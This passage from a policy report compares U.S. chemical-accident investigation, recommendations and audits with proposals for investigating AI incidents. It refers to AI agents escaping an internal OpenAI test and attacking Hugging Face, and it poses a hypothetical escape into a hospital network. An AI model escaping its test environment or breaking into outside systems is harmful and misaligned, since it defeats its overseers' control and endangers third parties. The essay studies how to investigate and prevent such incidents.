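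This is no reason for the Commission to hold back from enforcement. After Texas City, the United States needed both a penalty and an explanation, and OSHA and the Board both investigated. Europe has no second body to explain AI accidents.

### What an AI investigator would need

Arnold and Llerena's proposal for a federal investigator mainly concerns its legal powers. METR's earlier post is more useful on what an investigator should ask. Besides the six questions that OpenAI accepted, METR wanted investigators to find out whether an incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The August inquiry left out these three questions, though answering them would do most to prevent another attack.

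An investigation should not require harm to have occurred, for the same reasons that the reporting duty should not. An agent's unauthorised entry to an outside system, the theft of a frontier model or a developer's loss of control would each qualify. The investigator should have to open a case for the most serious incidents, as the Board must when a release kills a member of the public. It should be free to choose which of the others to investigate. It should also be able to study a hazard before any accident, as the Clean Air Act allows the Board to do. If it could handle seven full investigations a year, like the Board, it would have to be selective, since METR's catalogue already lists 44 incidents.

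An investigator of AI incidents also needs to choose the period it examines and follow evidence outside that period. The Torrance dispute suggests that Congress should write this power into the law, since a company may otherwise argue that only the incident itself is relevant. After the Hugging Face attack, an investigator would want to see the warnings from May and ask what else the agents could have reached, since a hospital or a power company might have had the same flaw.

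The investigator also needs the power to issue a preservation order, because a developer may destroy evidence while cleaning up after an incident. The investigator should be able to make the developer copy the affected machines and keep all relevant records unaltered on the day the investigator learns of the incident, before deciding whether to open a case.

Investigators also need to be able to run the model. The Board sends a broken valve to a laboratory, and the closest equivalent for an AI incident is to repeat the agents' test under controlled conditions. OpenAI itself asked whether the design of the test contributed to the attack. To find out, an investigator could run the same model on two sets of tasks, one with the impossible tasks and one without, with no route to the real internet. If the agents tried to break out only when the set contained impossible tasks, the test was a large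 part of the cause. If they tried in both, the training deserves more attention. Provided that the investigator controlled the instructions and kept the results, the model could stay on the company's hardware, which would reduce the risk of theft.

Publishing findings is harder for AI than for chemicals, because an AI transcript may contain an attack that still works. An AI investigator should nevertheless follow the Board's rule on trade secrets. A company would ask to withhold a passage and explain why, and the investigator would decide. For security details, the investigator could delay publication until the affected companies had fixed the flaw. Congress should be able to see everything, including withheld passages.

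The bar on using the Board's findings in damages suits is worth copying almost word for word. Legislators could also protect what staff tell investigators, so that an on-call engineer's honest account could not be used to sue or dismiss them. Regulators and prosecutors would remain free to collect their own evidence, because otherwise a company could avoid a penalty by confessing everything to the investigator.

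Money would be a bigger problem for an AI investigator than the Board's budget suggests. METR and Redwood's credits came to about $67,000 for each day on site. At that rate, the Board's entire $14 million would last about 210 days, with nothing left for salaries. Computing is getting cheaper and few investigations would need it every day, but an agency that couldn't afford to analyse the evidence would have to accept free credits from the companies it was investigating. Congress could instead require developers to provide computing after an incident, as the investigator directs. A statutory levy on large developers could pay for staff, and would be harder for the White House to remove in a single budget.

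Hiring would also be difficult, because AI companies pay engineers far more than the government does. The agency could borrow specialists from universities and groups such as METR, as Arnold and Llerena suggest. It would have to check them for conflicts of interest, since many own shares in a developer, used to work for one or hope to. If Congress chose to have a board, it should stagger the members' terms and let each member stay until a successor arrives. These two provisions would have prevented the Chemical Safety Board's problem in February 2027.

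### The case against a new agency

Opponents can say that a new investigator would duplicate other agencies' work, as the White House says the Chemical Safety Board does. The FBI already investigates hacking, and the FTC and state attorneys general can pursue companies that mislead the public. But none of them has the task of explaining to other developers why an agent escaped, and a criminal investigation may keep its evidence secret for years.

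A more serious worry is that legal powers would make companies less cooperative. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood more than a thousand unredacted transcripts within weeks, without a subpoena. A federal investigator might have faced months of argument over each one. The appeals court didn't settle the Torrance dispute until more than four years after the explosion. Developers might also write less down if they expected an agency to read it.

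The two kinds of inquiry can coexist, though. A company could still invite METR on the first day while the federal investigator secured the evidence and decided whether more work was needed. OpenAI would have had a stronger reason to offer good terms if the alternative had been a subpoena. Another drawback of the voluntary system, which its own participants describe, is that the researchers were thinking about future invitations as they edited their report. The law can also require companies to keep records, and a company without them would have trouble defending itself in any inquiry.

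Some people will also think it is too early for such an agency. No AI accident has killed people on the scale of Bhopal, and an agency set up now might have little to do or investigate the wrong kind of failure. It seems unlikely to lack work after three developers disclosed incidents in one summer. It could focus on the wrong failures, but a small agency that chooses its own cases can change direction more easily than a regulator can rewrite a rule. Congress waited for deaths in the chemical industry and still took eight years to get the Board working.

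The Board's record is the best argument against creating a similar one for AI. An AI investigator with 50 staff, two members and the threat of closure every year would struggle to question companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It could also give the public false confidence that someone was overseeing those companies.

That is a reason for a sturdier design, and perhaps for not creating a separate agency. Congress could add an AI office to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which has decades of experience and broad political support. To learn from companies that know more than it does, the NTSB lets a manufacturer's engineers join the fact-finding as a "party" to the investigation, but it excludes the company's lawyers and insurers, and its own staff write the analysis. OpenAI's engineers could have explained the software store and the scoring system in the same way,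 without OpenAI choosing the dates or editing the report. The AI office would need its own budget line and specialists, because otherwise plane crashes would always take priority.

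## Getting recommendations carried out

The Chemical Safety Board can't regulate, so it has to persuade others to act on its findings. It sends recommendations to companies, regulators, trade associations, unions and state governments. Recipients don't have to comply, but EPA and the Department of Labor, which includes OSHA, must respond within 180 days and give reasons if they refuse.

A body that investigates AI accidents would have a harder time getting its recommendations carried out. No federal regulator has general authority over frontier developers, so no federal agency could turn the recommendations into rules.

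### From the Board's vote to a closed file

The Clean Air Act requires EPA and the Department of Labor to reply to the Board's recommendations formally and in writing, and to state whether they will begin a rulemaking or issue an order. An agency that accepts only part of a recommendation, or departs from the Board's timetable, must explain why. The Board may also draft the rule it wants. Companies and trade associations have no legal duty to reply.

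CSB's *Board Order 022* sets out its procedure for recommendations. Each recommendation goes to a single recipient, is specific and measurable, and should normally have a causal link to the accident. The Board asks the recipient for a plan, a timetable and a named contact. If it hears nothing for 90 days, its staff write again, and after 270 days they propose marking the response unacceptable.

Recipients should normally carry out a recommendation within three to five years, though the Board accepts that regulators and legislatures may need longer. If the hazard is imminent, the Board can issue an urgent recommendation before it finishes the investigation, asking for a reply within 30 days and action within six months.

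The Board's members vote on every change in a recommendation's status. They may close a recommendation because the recipient carried it out or found an acceptable alternative. They may also close it because the plant has shut, or because the members have changed their minds or given up on it.

The CSB reports that it has issued 1,061 recommendations, of which 932 are closed and 129 are open. The 88% closure rate is not a success rate, because it includes recommendations that the Board gave up on. According to the January 2017 version of CSB's *Recommendations Statistics*, 599 recommendations had been closed by then. Recipients had carried out 523 of them to the Board's satisfaction, and the Board had given up on 23. The other 53 no longer applied, or the Board had withdrawn or replaced them. If those proportions still hold, recipients have satisfied about 810 of the 1,061, or roughly three-quarters.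 That is a good record for a body that cannot force recipients to act, although the figure gives a new alarm at one plant the same weight as a new federal rule.

The Board has been less successful at getting results on time. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Should Improve Its Recommendations Process* (2012) found that the Board did not consistently meet its own goals for timely action.

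### Counting the right events after Texas City

BP's managers had relied on injury rates that gave no warning of the 2005 explosion at Texas City. In its March 2007 report, the Board asked the American Petroleum Institute (API) and the United Steelworkers union to develop a standard for measuring process safety. API published it in April 2010 as Recommended Practice 754. It has four tiers:

- **Tier 1:** the most serious accidental releases, such as one that kills someone
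- **Tier 2:** releases with lesser consequences
- **Tier 3:** events that test the safeguards, such as a tower filling beyond its safe limit
- **Tier 4:** signs of poor management, such as overdue inspections

Companies use the first two tiers for public reporting and the others mainly inside the plant. The abnormal start-ups at Texas City would have counted in Tier 3, giving managers a figure that rose with the risk of an explosion. An AI developer could similarly count its agents' blocked attempts to leave a test environment.

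The standard took three years, which is quick for a whole industry. API could publish it without waiting for a legislature, and counting events costs much less than rebuilding a refinery. Oil companies also had good reason to show that they had learned from BP's disaster. But the industry controlled the drafting, and the union walked out over this in 2009.

### California's refinery rules

In August 2012 a corroded pipe ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, and the escaping vapour caught fire. Smoke spread across the San Francisco Bay Area, and about 15,000 people sought medical treatment. The CSB made 37 recommendations and published its final report in January 2015.

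California adopted special process safety rules for refineries in 2017, five years after the fire. The rules require companies to study how their equipment could corrode or crack, and to look for ways to remove a hazard before relying on procedures to control it. They also give workers a larger part in these reviews. Reliance on procedures was the weakness the Board later found at Shell's Monaca plant.

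California could act without the federal government because it runs its own workplace safety programme and can set stricter standards than OSHA's. Refinery workers, local residents and the BlueGreen Alliance, a coalition of unions and environmental groups, also campaigned for the rules, according to the union's account in Occupational Health & Safety's *California Board Rejects Changes to Refinery Worker Safety Rules* (2026).

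Those supporters have had to defend the rules since. The Western States Petroleum Association, an oil industry group, went to court and reached a settlement with the state attorney general's office. The settlement led to proposed revisions, which the state's workplace standards board unanimously rejected in September 2026. The Chemical Safety Board had closed one of its Richmond recommendations to California's governor and legislature only that March, 11 years after the final report, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB Updated the Status of 8 Investigation Recommendations* (2026).

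### Valves that nobody could reach

Three large fires in 2019 got worse because workers could not safely reach the valves that would have cut off the fuel. The first burned for days at a chemical storage terminal in Deer Park, Texas. The second did about $750 million of damage to a Philadelphia refinery, which never reopened. The third, at a chemical plant in Port Neches, Texas, lasted more than a month and followed explosions that did $153 million of damage to nearby homes and businesses.

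The CSB made three recommendations in *Remote Isolation of Process Equipment* (July 2024). It asked API to specify when a plant needs valves that close automatically or from a safe distance, and to write "shall" instead of "should". It asked EPA and OSHA to make companies evaluate the need for such valves in their hazard analyses. The request to the two agencies was modest, since a company could do the evaluation and still decide against the valves.

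API took 22 months to complete its response to the recommendation. It changed "should" to "shall" in several clauses of its guide to refinery valves and added requirements for vessels that store flammable liquids (Messer 2026, *Board Action Report*). The Board closed the recommendation in July 2026, judging the new text broadly applicable to industry. But two of the three fires were not at refineries, and a terminal operator may not think to consult a refinery guide.

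EPA and OSHA have not made the change after 28 months. On 12 November 2026 the Board renewed its warning with a video about the three fires, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026). To make such a change, a federal agency has to propose a rule, estimate its costs and consider public comments, and it usually has to defend the result in court. EPA has also spent much of 2026 trying to loosen its rule, which the Board wants strengthened.

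The 180-day deadline does little about this, because an agency can meet it and still change nothing. OSHA's lack of a general standard for combustible dust is an older example. Safety+Health's *CSB meets on OSHA, 'most wanted' list* reported in 2013 that the Board had voted OSHA's response unacceptable and made dust the first item on its "most wanted" list. Dust is still one of the Board's advocacy priorities.

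### A recommendation about test records

Suppose AI agents escape from a developer's internal test and break into a hospital's network. The developer deletes its logs after 30 days, so investigators cannot reconstruct how the agents got out. But they learn from an old email that agents had escaped once before, and that the team reviewing the next test had no record of that escape.

The investigator decides that developers should log high-risk internal tests in full and keep the logs for a year where the agents can't access them. This recommendation would meet the Board's criteria, because the missing records contributed to the accident and an outsider could check whether a developer had complied. As the Board does, the investigator would write separately to each recipient.

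| Recipient | Request | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Start keeping the records now | Covers one company, if it agrees |
| Frontier Model Forum | Write a shared standard | Voluntary; six member companies |
| Commerce Department's AI centre | Specify what a complete record contains | Cannot impose it |
| California's legislature | Add the duty to SB 53 | May take years |
| New York's regulator | Require the records of registered developers | May lack the power |
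| Insurers | Refuse cover to developers without records | Large developers may not need cover |

None of these recipients would have to reply. The developer could act fastest, since its engineers might need only a few days to change how long it keeps a log, but that change wouldn't help if the next escape happened at a different company.

The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest equivalent to API. Its members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Since March 2025 they have had a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) reports that this sharing has already led to safety improvements at member companies, though it does not describe any. A standard on records would be a natural next step. However, the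 Forum does not include SpaceXAI, and it would be writing rules for its own members with no union to object if the rules were weak.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has the technical staff to write a more independent version. It works with developers through voluntary agreements and does not regulate them, but its guidance could gain legal weight, as API's tank standard did when Washington State used it to show what the mill at Longview should have done. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would gain powers over developers and become the obvious recipient of recommendations.

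For now, only the states could make the record-keeping duty binding under American law. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports but cannot add the duty to SB 53, so the investigator would have to write to the legislature. New York's law creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which has long examined banks and insurers. That office could act sooner if its rule-making power extends to test records. One state's rule could have a wide effect because a developer is unlikely to keep separate logs for each state. The investigator could also write to the European Commission, whose rules apply to American developers that sell in Europe.

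Insurers have inspected steam boilers for more than a century because they pay when one explodes. They could make good test records a condition of cover for AI developers without waiting for legislation. But an escape that harms nobody costs an insurer nothing. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can also pay for most accidents itself, so insurers would probably have more influence over smaller developers.

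I would send the first recommendations to the developer, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and California's legislature. The developer could fix its own tests at once. The centre could work out detailed testing standards, which the legislature could then make compulsory.

### Making developers reply

One chemical case suggests that companies may ignore recommendations they have no duty to answer. An explosion at Yenkin-Majestic's resin plant in Columbus, Ohio, killed a worker in April 2021. The Board made five recommendations to the company in November 2023 and sent it three letters, the last one nine days after the company pleaded guilty to a federal crime connected with the explosion. The company has not responded, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Says Company Has Not Acted on Recommendations* (2026).

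Didion Milling, a Wisconsin company where dust explosions killed five workers in 2017, eventually cooperated. The Board publicly criticised the company in August 2025 and about a month later rated its response to nine recommendations acceptable, according to Coyle's *CSB Updated the Status of 15 Incident Recommendations* (2025). AIHA's *Site of 2017 Combustible Dust Explosions Implements CSB Recommendations* (2026) reports that Didion had carried out all the Board's recommendations to it by August 2026. The timing suggests that publicity helped, although the company may already have been working on the changes.

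OSHA lets a company reject a recommendation from its own hazard analysis team only on one of four accepted grounds, but the company can ignore a recommendation from the Chemical Safety Board without giving a reason, even if the recommendation followed a fatal accident.

An AI law could require every large developer, including those not involved in the incident, to reply to a recommendation within 30 days. Each developer would accept it and give a date for carrying it out, propose an alternative, or refuse and explain why. The law would penalize developers for failing to reply, but not for refusing. Developers would publish their replies, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The law would cover perhaps a dozen companies, so a journalist could compare all the replies in an afternoon.

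Requiring developers to reply to recommendations would work better than requiring only agencies to reply, at least while there is no federal AI regulator. A developer can also change its own practice without public comments or a court case. Any AI regulator that Congress creates later should also have to reply, because some companies will refuse to carry out recommendations unless a binding rule requires it.

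A developer could also accept a recommendation and quietly drop it a year later. In 2017 the Board's procedures required its staff to periodically survey important closed recommendations to see whether recipients were still following them. An AI investigator would need to do this more often, perhaps after each major model release, because developers rebuild their test systems frequently.

### Should the investigator be able to give orders?

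Some people think advice is too weak for AI. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes an agency that could order changes. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case", a safety case limited to certain extreme risks. The developer would then have 24 hours to report any event that weakened one of the case's claims. The agency could investigate the root cause and require all relevant developers to improve their security and safety procedures.

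Under this scheme, a single accident would be enough for the agency to order every developer with a released frontier system to keep test records. A company like Yenkin-Majestic could not ignore the agency's letters.

Ortega bases the proposal partly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which both investigates accidents and makes rules. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the commission stationed at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant. But after a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, it did not issue new fire rules until 1980. California took about as long to issue its refinery rules, and API took less time to issue both of its standards, so the power to give orders does not guarantee speed. In aviation, another of Ortega's models, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, makes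 the rules.

The main objection is the Senate committee's old one, that an agency is slow to find fault with its own rules. Engineers may also be less candid with an investigator who can give their employer orders. Another problem is that the proposal covers only systems a developer has released to the public. Ortega notes that it could in principle extend to internal use, but as written it would miss an escape from an internal test like the one at OpenAI.

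Ortega is right that some hazards cannot wait for a legislature. If an investigator finds that agents at one company escaped through a flaw in widely used software, other companies may be running tests with the same flaw that night. The investigator could have a narrow power to order all developers to disconnect such tests for up to 30 days. A separate official, perhaps the Secretary of Commerce, would then extend the order or let it lapse. A permanent duty to keep records for a year is less urgent, so a regulator or legislature could consult the companies first and decide whether a year is the right length.

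## Checking compliance, and whether the chemical rules have worked

Chemical companies audit their own safety programmes every three years, and government inspectors visit only a small share of plants. EPA has twice written a rule that would make plants hire an outside auditor after an accident, but no plant has yet had to comply with either version.

Reported accidents at plants covered by EPA's rule fell by almost half between 2014 and 2023. The rules probably caused some of the decline, but the data can't show how much. AI law will soon raise the same questions, because Illinois will require outside audits of large developers from 2028, and Anthropic and OpenAI have already given outside evaluators access.

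### What a self-audit can find

EPA and OSHA both require an audit every three years. At least one person who knows the process must take part. The company must write a report, decide how to respond to each finding, correct the deficiencies and keep the two latest reports.

This compliance audit mainly checks whether the company has done what the rule requires. An auditor can confirm that the hazard analysis is less than five years old, that an operator sat on the team and that someone closed each recommendation. But the auditor may not notice a missing scenario or a weak safeguard. Shell's analysis at Monaca might well have passed an audit, because it had identified the backflow that later blew up a furnace. But Shell mistakenly relied on procedures to prevent the backflow.

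Staff who audit their own plant know where to look, but they may have to criticise a colleague or the manager who sets their budget. Even in its 2026 proposal to loosen the rule, EPA says it still believes some plants do not audit themselves adequately.

### Inspections and fines

In 2009 EPA's inspector general reported that the agency had never inspected or audited 296 of the 493 plants it had identified as high-risk. OSHA's record was worse. The Chemical Safety Board's Texas City report found that between 1995 and 2005 federal OSHA carried out nine of its most thorough planned inspections in the industries it was targeting, none of them at a refinery. Both agencies have since done more, but there are still too many plants for them to inspect each one often. An agency that visited 400 plants a year would need about 29 years to visit all 11,500 on EPA's register.

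The Clean Air Act allows civil penalties of about $124,000 a day for each violation, at 2025 rates. OSHA's maximum is much lower, at $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one. How well a fine deters depends on the chance of getting caught. At 400 inspections a year, a plant has about a 3.5% chance of being inspected in any one year. A company that saved $200,000 a year by skipping maintenance would therefore come out ahead on average unless an inspection led to a fine of more than about $5.7 million. A careless plant's chance of inspection is higher than 3.5%, since EPA tries to inspect the riskier plants first and an accident brings inspectors anyway.

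There is good evidence that inspections change what companies do. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, compared 409 workplaces that California's workplace safety agency had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that it could have picked but didn't. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries by 26% more. Because the agency chose at random, the inspections almost certainly caused the difference. But the study counted everyday injuries, which can fall while the risk of an explosion remains, as happened at BP's Texas City refinery.

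### Nine years of argument over outside auditors

After the 2013 explosion at West, Texas, President Obama ordered EPA and OSHA to reconsider their rules. EPA first required outside audits in 2017. It has since reversed its position twice and may be about to do so again.

| Year | Outside audit required | EPA's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | After one accident | Poor self-audits had contributed to accidents |
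| 2019 | No general requirement | Better to pursue the weak plants individually |
| 2024 | After one accident, from May 2027 | Neighbours should not have to suffer a second |
| 2026 (proposal) | None, or after two accidents in five years | No data showing that audits prevent accidents |

Industry groups and several states petitioned against the 2017 amendments, and the first Trump administration suspended them. Most of the key provisions never took effect, according to EPA's *Risk Management Program Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention Final Rule* page. In 2019 EPA concluded that it would do better to improve performance at a subset of plants than to place new duties on all of them. It also cited a 2016 panel on small businesses that doubted there were enough qualified and independent auditors.

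The Biden administration's first draft, in 2022, would have required an outside audit after two accidents within five years, with a stricter test for some refineries and chemical plants close to one another. The final rule required an audit after a single accident because, according to EPA (2024), serious accidents were continuing. A coalition of trade associations asked EPA to reconsider the rule in May 2024. EPA refused that December, then announced in March 2025, under President Trump, that it would reconsider.

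The February 2026 proposal offers two options. EPA could drop the requirement for outside audits, though it would still order them in settlements with plants that break the rules. Or it could require them only after a second accident within five years, collect data on the results, and let the requirement lapse after ten years. Under either option, regulators could no longer order an audit on the grounds that conditions at a plant looked dangerous.

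EPA had received about 31,000 comments when the comment period closed in May, according to Spencer Fane. The firm expected a final rule in late 2026, but EPA had apparently not issued one by early December. Unless it issues one, the 2024 requirement will apply from 10 May 2027.

### What the audits would cost

EPA estimated in its *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2023) that the 2024 rule would cost $257 million a year. Outside audits account for $7.5 million of that, or about 3%. Two-thirds of the total comes from requiring some refineries and chemical plants to adopt a safer measure, such as a blast wall or a less dangerous chemical. The American Chemistry Council (2024) called the assumptions behind EPA's analysis deficient.

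The analysis could not estimate how many accidents the rule would prevent, so it calculated how many the rule would have to prevent to cover its cost. An average accident did about $5.5 million of measurable damage, so the rule would have to prevent 47 of the roughly 100 accidents each year. That is a large share for any rule to prevent, although preventing one very costly accident a year would also be enough.

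The audits would cost $7.5 million a year for roughly 100 accidents, or around $75,000 per audit. By the same method, they would pay for themselves if they prevented one or two average accidents a year. Industry can reasonably argue that the safer-technology requirement costs too much, but that argument doesn't apply to the audits.

EPA now objects that it lacks data on whether outside audits work. It does lack this data, but it has never kept a general requirement in place long enough to produce any. EPA says that audits ordered in individual settlements brought "clear direct benefit."

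### Which plants should have one?

According to EPA data, 522 (65%) of the 801 plants that had an accident between 2004 and 2013 did not have another within ten years. EPA treats this as a reason not to audit a plant after its first accident.

The other 35% deserve more attention, because only about 7% of the plants on the register (757) had at least one accident between 2014 and 2023. A plant that has had one accident is therefore about five times as likely as the average plant to have one in the following decade. Some of the difference must come from size, because a large refinery has more pipes that can leak than a cold store. But a regulator choosing where to send auditors only needs to know where the next accident is likely, and one past accident is a fairly good guide.

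The second option in the proposal would at least produce evidence, but perhaps not very good evidence. EPA suggests comparing each plant's accidents before and after its audit. A plant with two accidents in five years has probably had bad luck as well as bad management, so it will tend to have fewer accidents after the audit, which would make the audit look effective even if it achieved nothing.

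Assigning auditors at random would solve this. After a first accident, half the plants would get an outside auditor and half would audit themselves. Suppose 35% of the self-auditing plants had another accident within ten years, compared with 25% of the plants with outside auditors. With 400 plants in each group, that ten-point gap would be about three times the standard error, so the trial would probably detect it. The trial would take well over a decade, because only about 75 plants a year had a first accident in EPA's ten-year data. Researchers could compare the number of violations inspectors found afterwards sooner, though this would be a less direct measure.

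The 2024 rule is also meant to keep auditors independent, although the plant still picks and pays them. Auditing firm staff who worked on the audit may not take a job with the company for two years. The company must respond to the findings within 90 days, a senior officer must certify the response, and the board's audit committee must receive it. EPA's second option would drop the two-year ban and the report to the board. EPA worries that the ban would deter experts, who are already scarce.

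Earthjustice and 11 other groups want EPA to keep both and to exclude company staff from audit teams, according to Earthjustice's *Comments of Utah Physicians for a Healthy Environment* (2026). They are right about the board, since a report sent only to the plant manager may never reach anyone more senior. EPA has the better argument on staff, because an outsider may need an operator to explain how the plant really runs, and the lead auditor must still be independent.

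### What the accident counts show

A company must report an accident in its plan if a listed chemical, held above the threshold, escaped from a covered process and killed or injured someone or did significant damage on the site. Known harm outside the fence also counts. For 2004 to 2013, EPA's database gave these yearly totals:

| 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
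|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 197 | 152 | 140 | 204 | 168 | 149 | 128 | 138 | 118 | 123 |

In its 2026 proposal, EPA reports 147 accidents in 2014 and 81 in 2023. The number of registered plants also fell, from 12,396 to 11,510, but the accident rate still dropped by about 41%, from 11.9 per 1,000 plants to 7.0, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. (In another passage, EPA gives the same two counts for Program 3 plants alone, so one of the labels must be wrong.)

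Recent counts may still be too low. EPA's 2023 analysis gives an average of 124 accidents a year for 2011 to 2020 and 98 for 2016 to 2020, which implies about 150 a year for 2011 to 2015. The table's older counts for 2011, 2012 and 2013 are well below that. The most likely explanation is that some plants reported late and EPA's later database includes those reports. If so, the figure of 81 for 2023 will probably rise too.

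Accident counts don't show how unevenly the harm is distributed. EPA's figures for 2016 to 2020 cover 488 accidents, which killed 18 people, all on site, and did $2.7 billion of measurable damage. Half the accidents cost $50,000 or less, while one cost $700 million, about a quarter of the five-year total. A rule that prevented 50 accidents costing $50,000 each would lower the count far more than one that prevented the $700 million accident, but it would save only $2.5 million.

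Injuries are even more concentrated in a few accidents. Since 2004, accidents at covered plants have injured 20,150 people or sent them for treatment, and have done $6.74 billion of property damage, according to Earthjustice. About 15,000 people sought treatment after the 2012 refinery fire in Richmond, California, so that fire probably accounts for most of the 20,150.

Deaths have fallen less than accidents. Adhesives & Sealants Industry's *EPA Amends Risk Management Program for Chemical Facilities* reported nearly 60 deaths in the ten years that EPA reviewed for its 2017 rule, or about six a year. Subtracting those from Earthjustice's total of 113 deaths since 2004 leaves about 4.5 a year for the period after those ten years. With numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance.

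These totals probably also leave out some of the worst disasters, including those at West and Longview, because the chemicals involved were not on EPA's list.

EPA points out that most plants have no accidents and takes this as a sign that their prevention programmes already work. About 93% of plants had none in the decade to 2023. However, if every plant in the country had the same 1% chance of an accident each year, about 90% would still go ten years without one (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904), so we can infer very little about any particular plant from its clean record.

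### Did the rules cause the fall?

OSHA issued its standard in 1992, and nobody collected comparable accident counts before then. EPA received the first plans in 1999, and they covered the previous five years, so the earliest figures come from a period when OSHA's standard already applied and EPA's rule mostly didn't.

Kleindorfer, Belke and colleagues (2003) analysed those first plans in *Accident Epidemiology and the U.S. Chemical Industry*. More than 15,000 plants had filed, and about 8% reported roughly 1,900 accidents, or nearly 400 a year. From 2004 to 2013 the average was about 150 a year. The steepest fall on record therefore came while EPA's rule was taking effect, as one would expect if the rule worked.

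At the same time, though, companies were still carrying out OSHA's standard, which had given them until 1997 to finish their first hazard analyses, and sensors and automatic controls were improving. Some plants also left the register, which is a success for the rule if they reduced their stocks but not if they closed or moved production abroad. Reporting may have changed too, because the form was new in 1999 and cautious companies may have listed minor events that they later learned to leave out. Companies decide for themselves whether damage was "significant", and EPA also has a problem with plants that fail to report at all.

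A better test would compare plants just above the chemical thresholds with similar plants just below them. EPA collects accident histories only from plants above the thresholds, so the data for plants below them are missing.

New Jersey offers a partial substitute, because it has long required plants to study safer technology. In 2019 EPA found that states and localities with such programmes had no fewer accidents than the country as a whole, and concluded that a national requirement would probably not help. In 2022 it re-examined New Jersey and decided that the relevant industries there had too few accidents, between zero and two a year, to support any conclusion. The second reading was correct, because a single extra accident doubles the rate in a state that has one a year.

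EPA has also used the national trend to support opposite policies. In 2024 it stressed that serious accidents were continuing, and in 2026 that they were becoming rarer. Both statements are true, but neither shows whether another rule would prevent more accidents.

The decline is consistent with the rules having helped a lot or only a little. It counts against the claim that letting companies choose their equipment leads to ever more accidents. Based on timing alone, I would guess that the rules had a real effect, mostly in their first decade.

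### Research on management-based regulation

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage at which government steps in. Government can tell a company how to plan, which equipment to use or what result to achieve. They argue that planning rules suit industries where companies differ too much for one technical standard and where government can't easily measure the result. Chemical safety meets both conditions, since plants vary widely and disasters are too rare to be a good measure of safety. They also warn that a company whose interests differ from the public's may write a plan without acting on it, so officials still have to check.

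The best evidence that planning rules work comes from pollution control. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, Bennear (2007) compared plants over time in states that did and did not require manufacturers to plan how they could use and release fewer toxic chemicals. Plants that had to make plans cut their releases by about 30% more, but the effect faded after around six years. Perhaps companies made the cheap improvements first and then ran out. If hazard analysis works the same way, a plant will gain most from its first study and less from each renewal, particularly if the team copies the previous study.

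Pollution is also easier to study than accidents. A factory emits chemicals every day and reports the amount in pounds, so researchers can detect a modest change. They have no equivalent measure of how likely a plant is to have an accident.

Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply the idea to AI in *Leashes, Not Guardrails*. They argue that AI systems are too varied and change too quickly for fixed barriers. Just as a leash lets a dog explore while someone keeps hold of it, the law could let developers try new things while requiring them to watch for risks and respond to them. Coglianese and Crum accept that regulators would have to stay vigilant.

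AI meets both of Coglianese and Lazer's conditions, so planning rules are a sensible place to start. Part of the case for such rules is that the company understands its process better than the government does. AI developers do know more about their models than a regulator, but they often can't explain why a model behaved as it did, whereas a refinery's engineers know why their tower overflows. AI developers' plans will therefore miss more than a refinery's.

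### Who picks, pays and dismisses the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, shows how much this matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which covered 473 factories. Some went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

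Under the old system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. The reassigned auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited later polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the central fund and the repeat measurements. The experiment is still the strongest reason to doubt an audit when the company has chosen and paid the auditor.

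By that standard, the checks on AI developers vary a good deal:

- **Illinois.** Unless the state decides otherwise, each developer will presumably choose and pay its own auditor, as a chemical plant would under EPA's 2024 rule.
- **The FRONTIER Act.** Under this bill, the outside bodies that assess the very largest developers would need a licence. An assessor that could lose its licence would have to worry about the government as well as its client.
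- **California's SB 813.** As Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, the bill would have let the state attorney general approve private verifiers. Developers that a verifier certified would have gained some protection against lawsuits. Verifiers might have competed for clients by going easy on them, so nearly everything would have depended on how strictly the attorney general policed them.
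- **Anthropic.** The company chose METR to work inside it but can't veto METR's reports.
- **OpenAI.** In November 2026 it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Anthropic compares METR's role to the role of examiners who work inside large banks. The two may look alike day to day, but a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away. Their agency employs them and charges banks fees to recover the cost. METR usually refuses payment, which removes one source of pressure, but it still depends on Anthropic for access.

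Even so, these voluntary arrangements may find more than a legal audit would. An Illinois auditor who visits once a year will probably spend much of the visit checking whether the developer followed its own safety framework. A developer that promised little would pass easily, much as a plant with a poor hazard analysis can pass a compliance audit. Someone who works in the building all year can notice that a team has stopped running a test, or that staff no longer trust a monitor.

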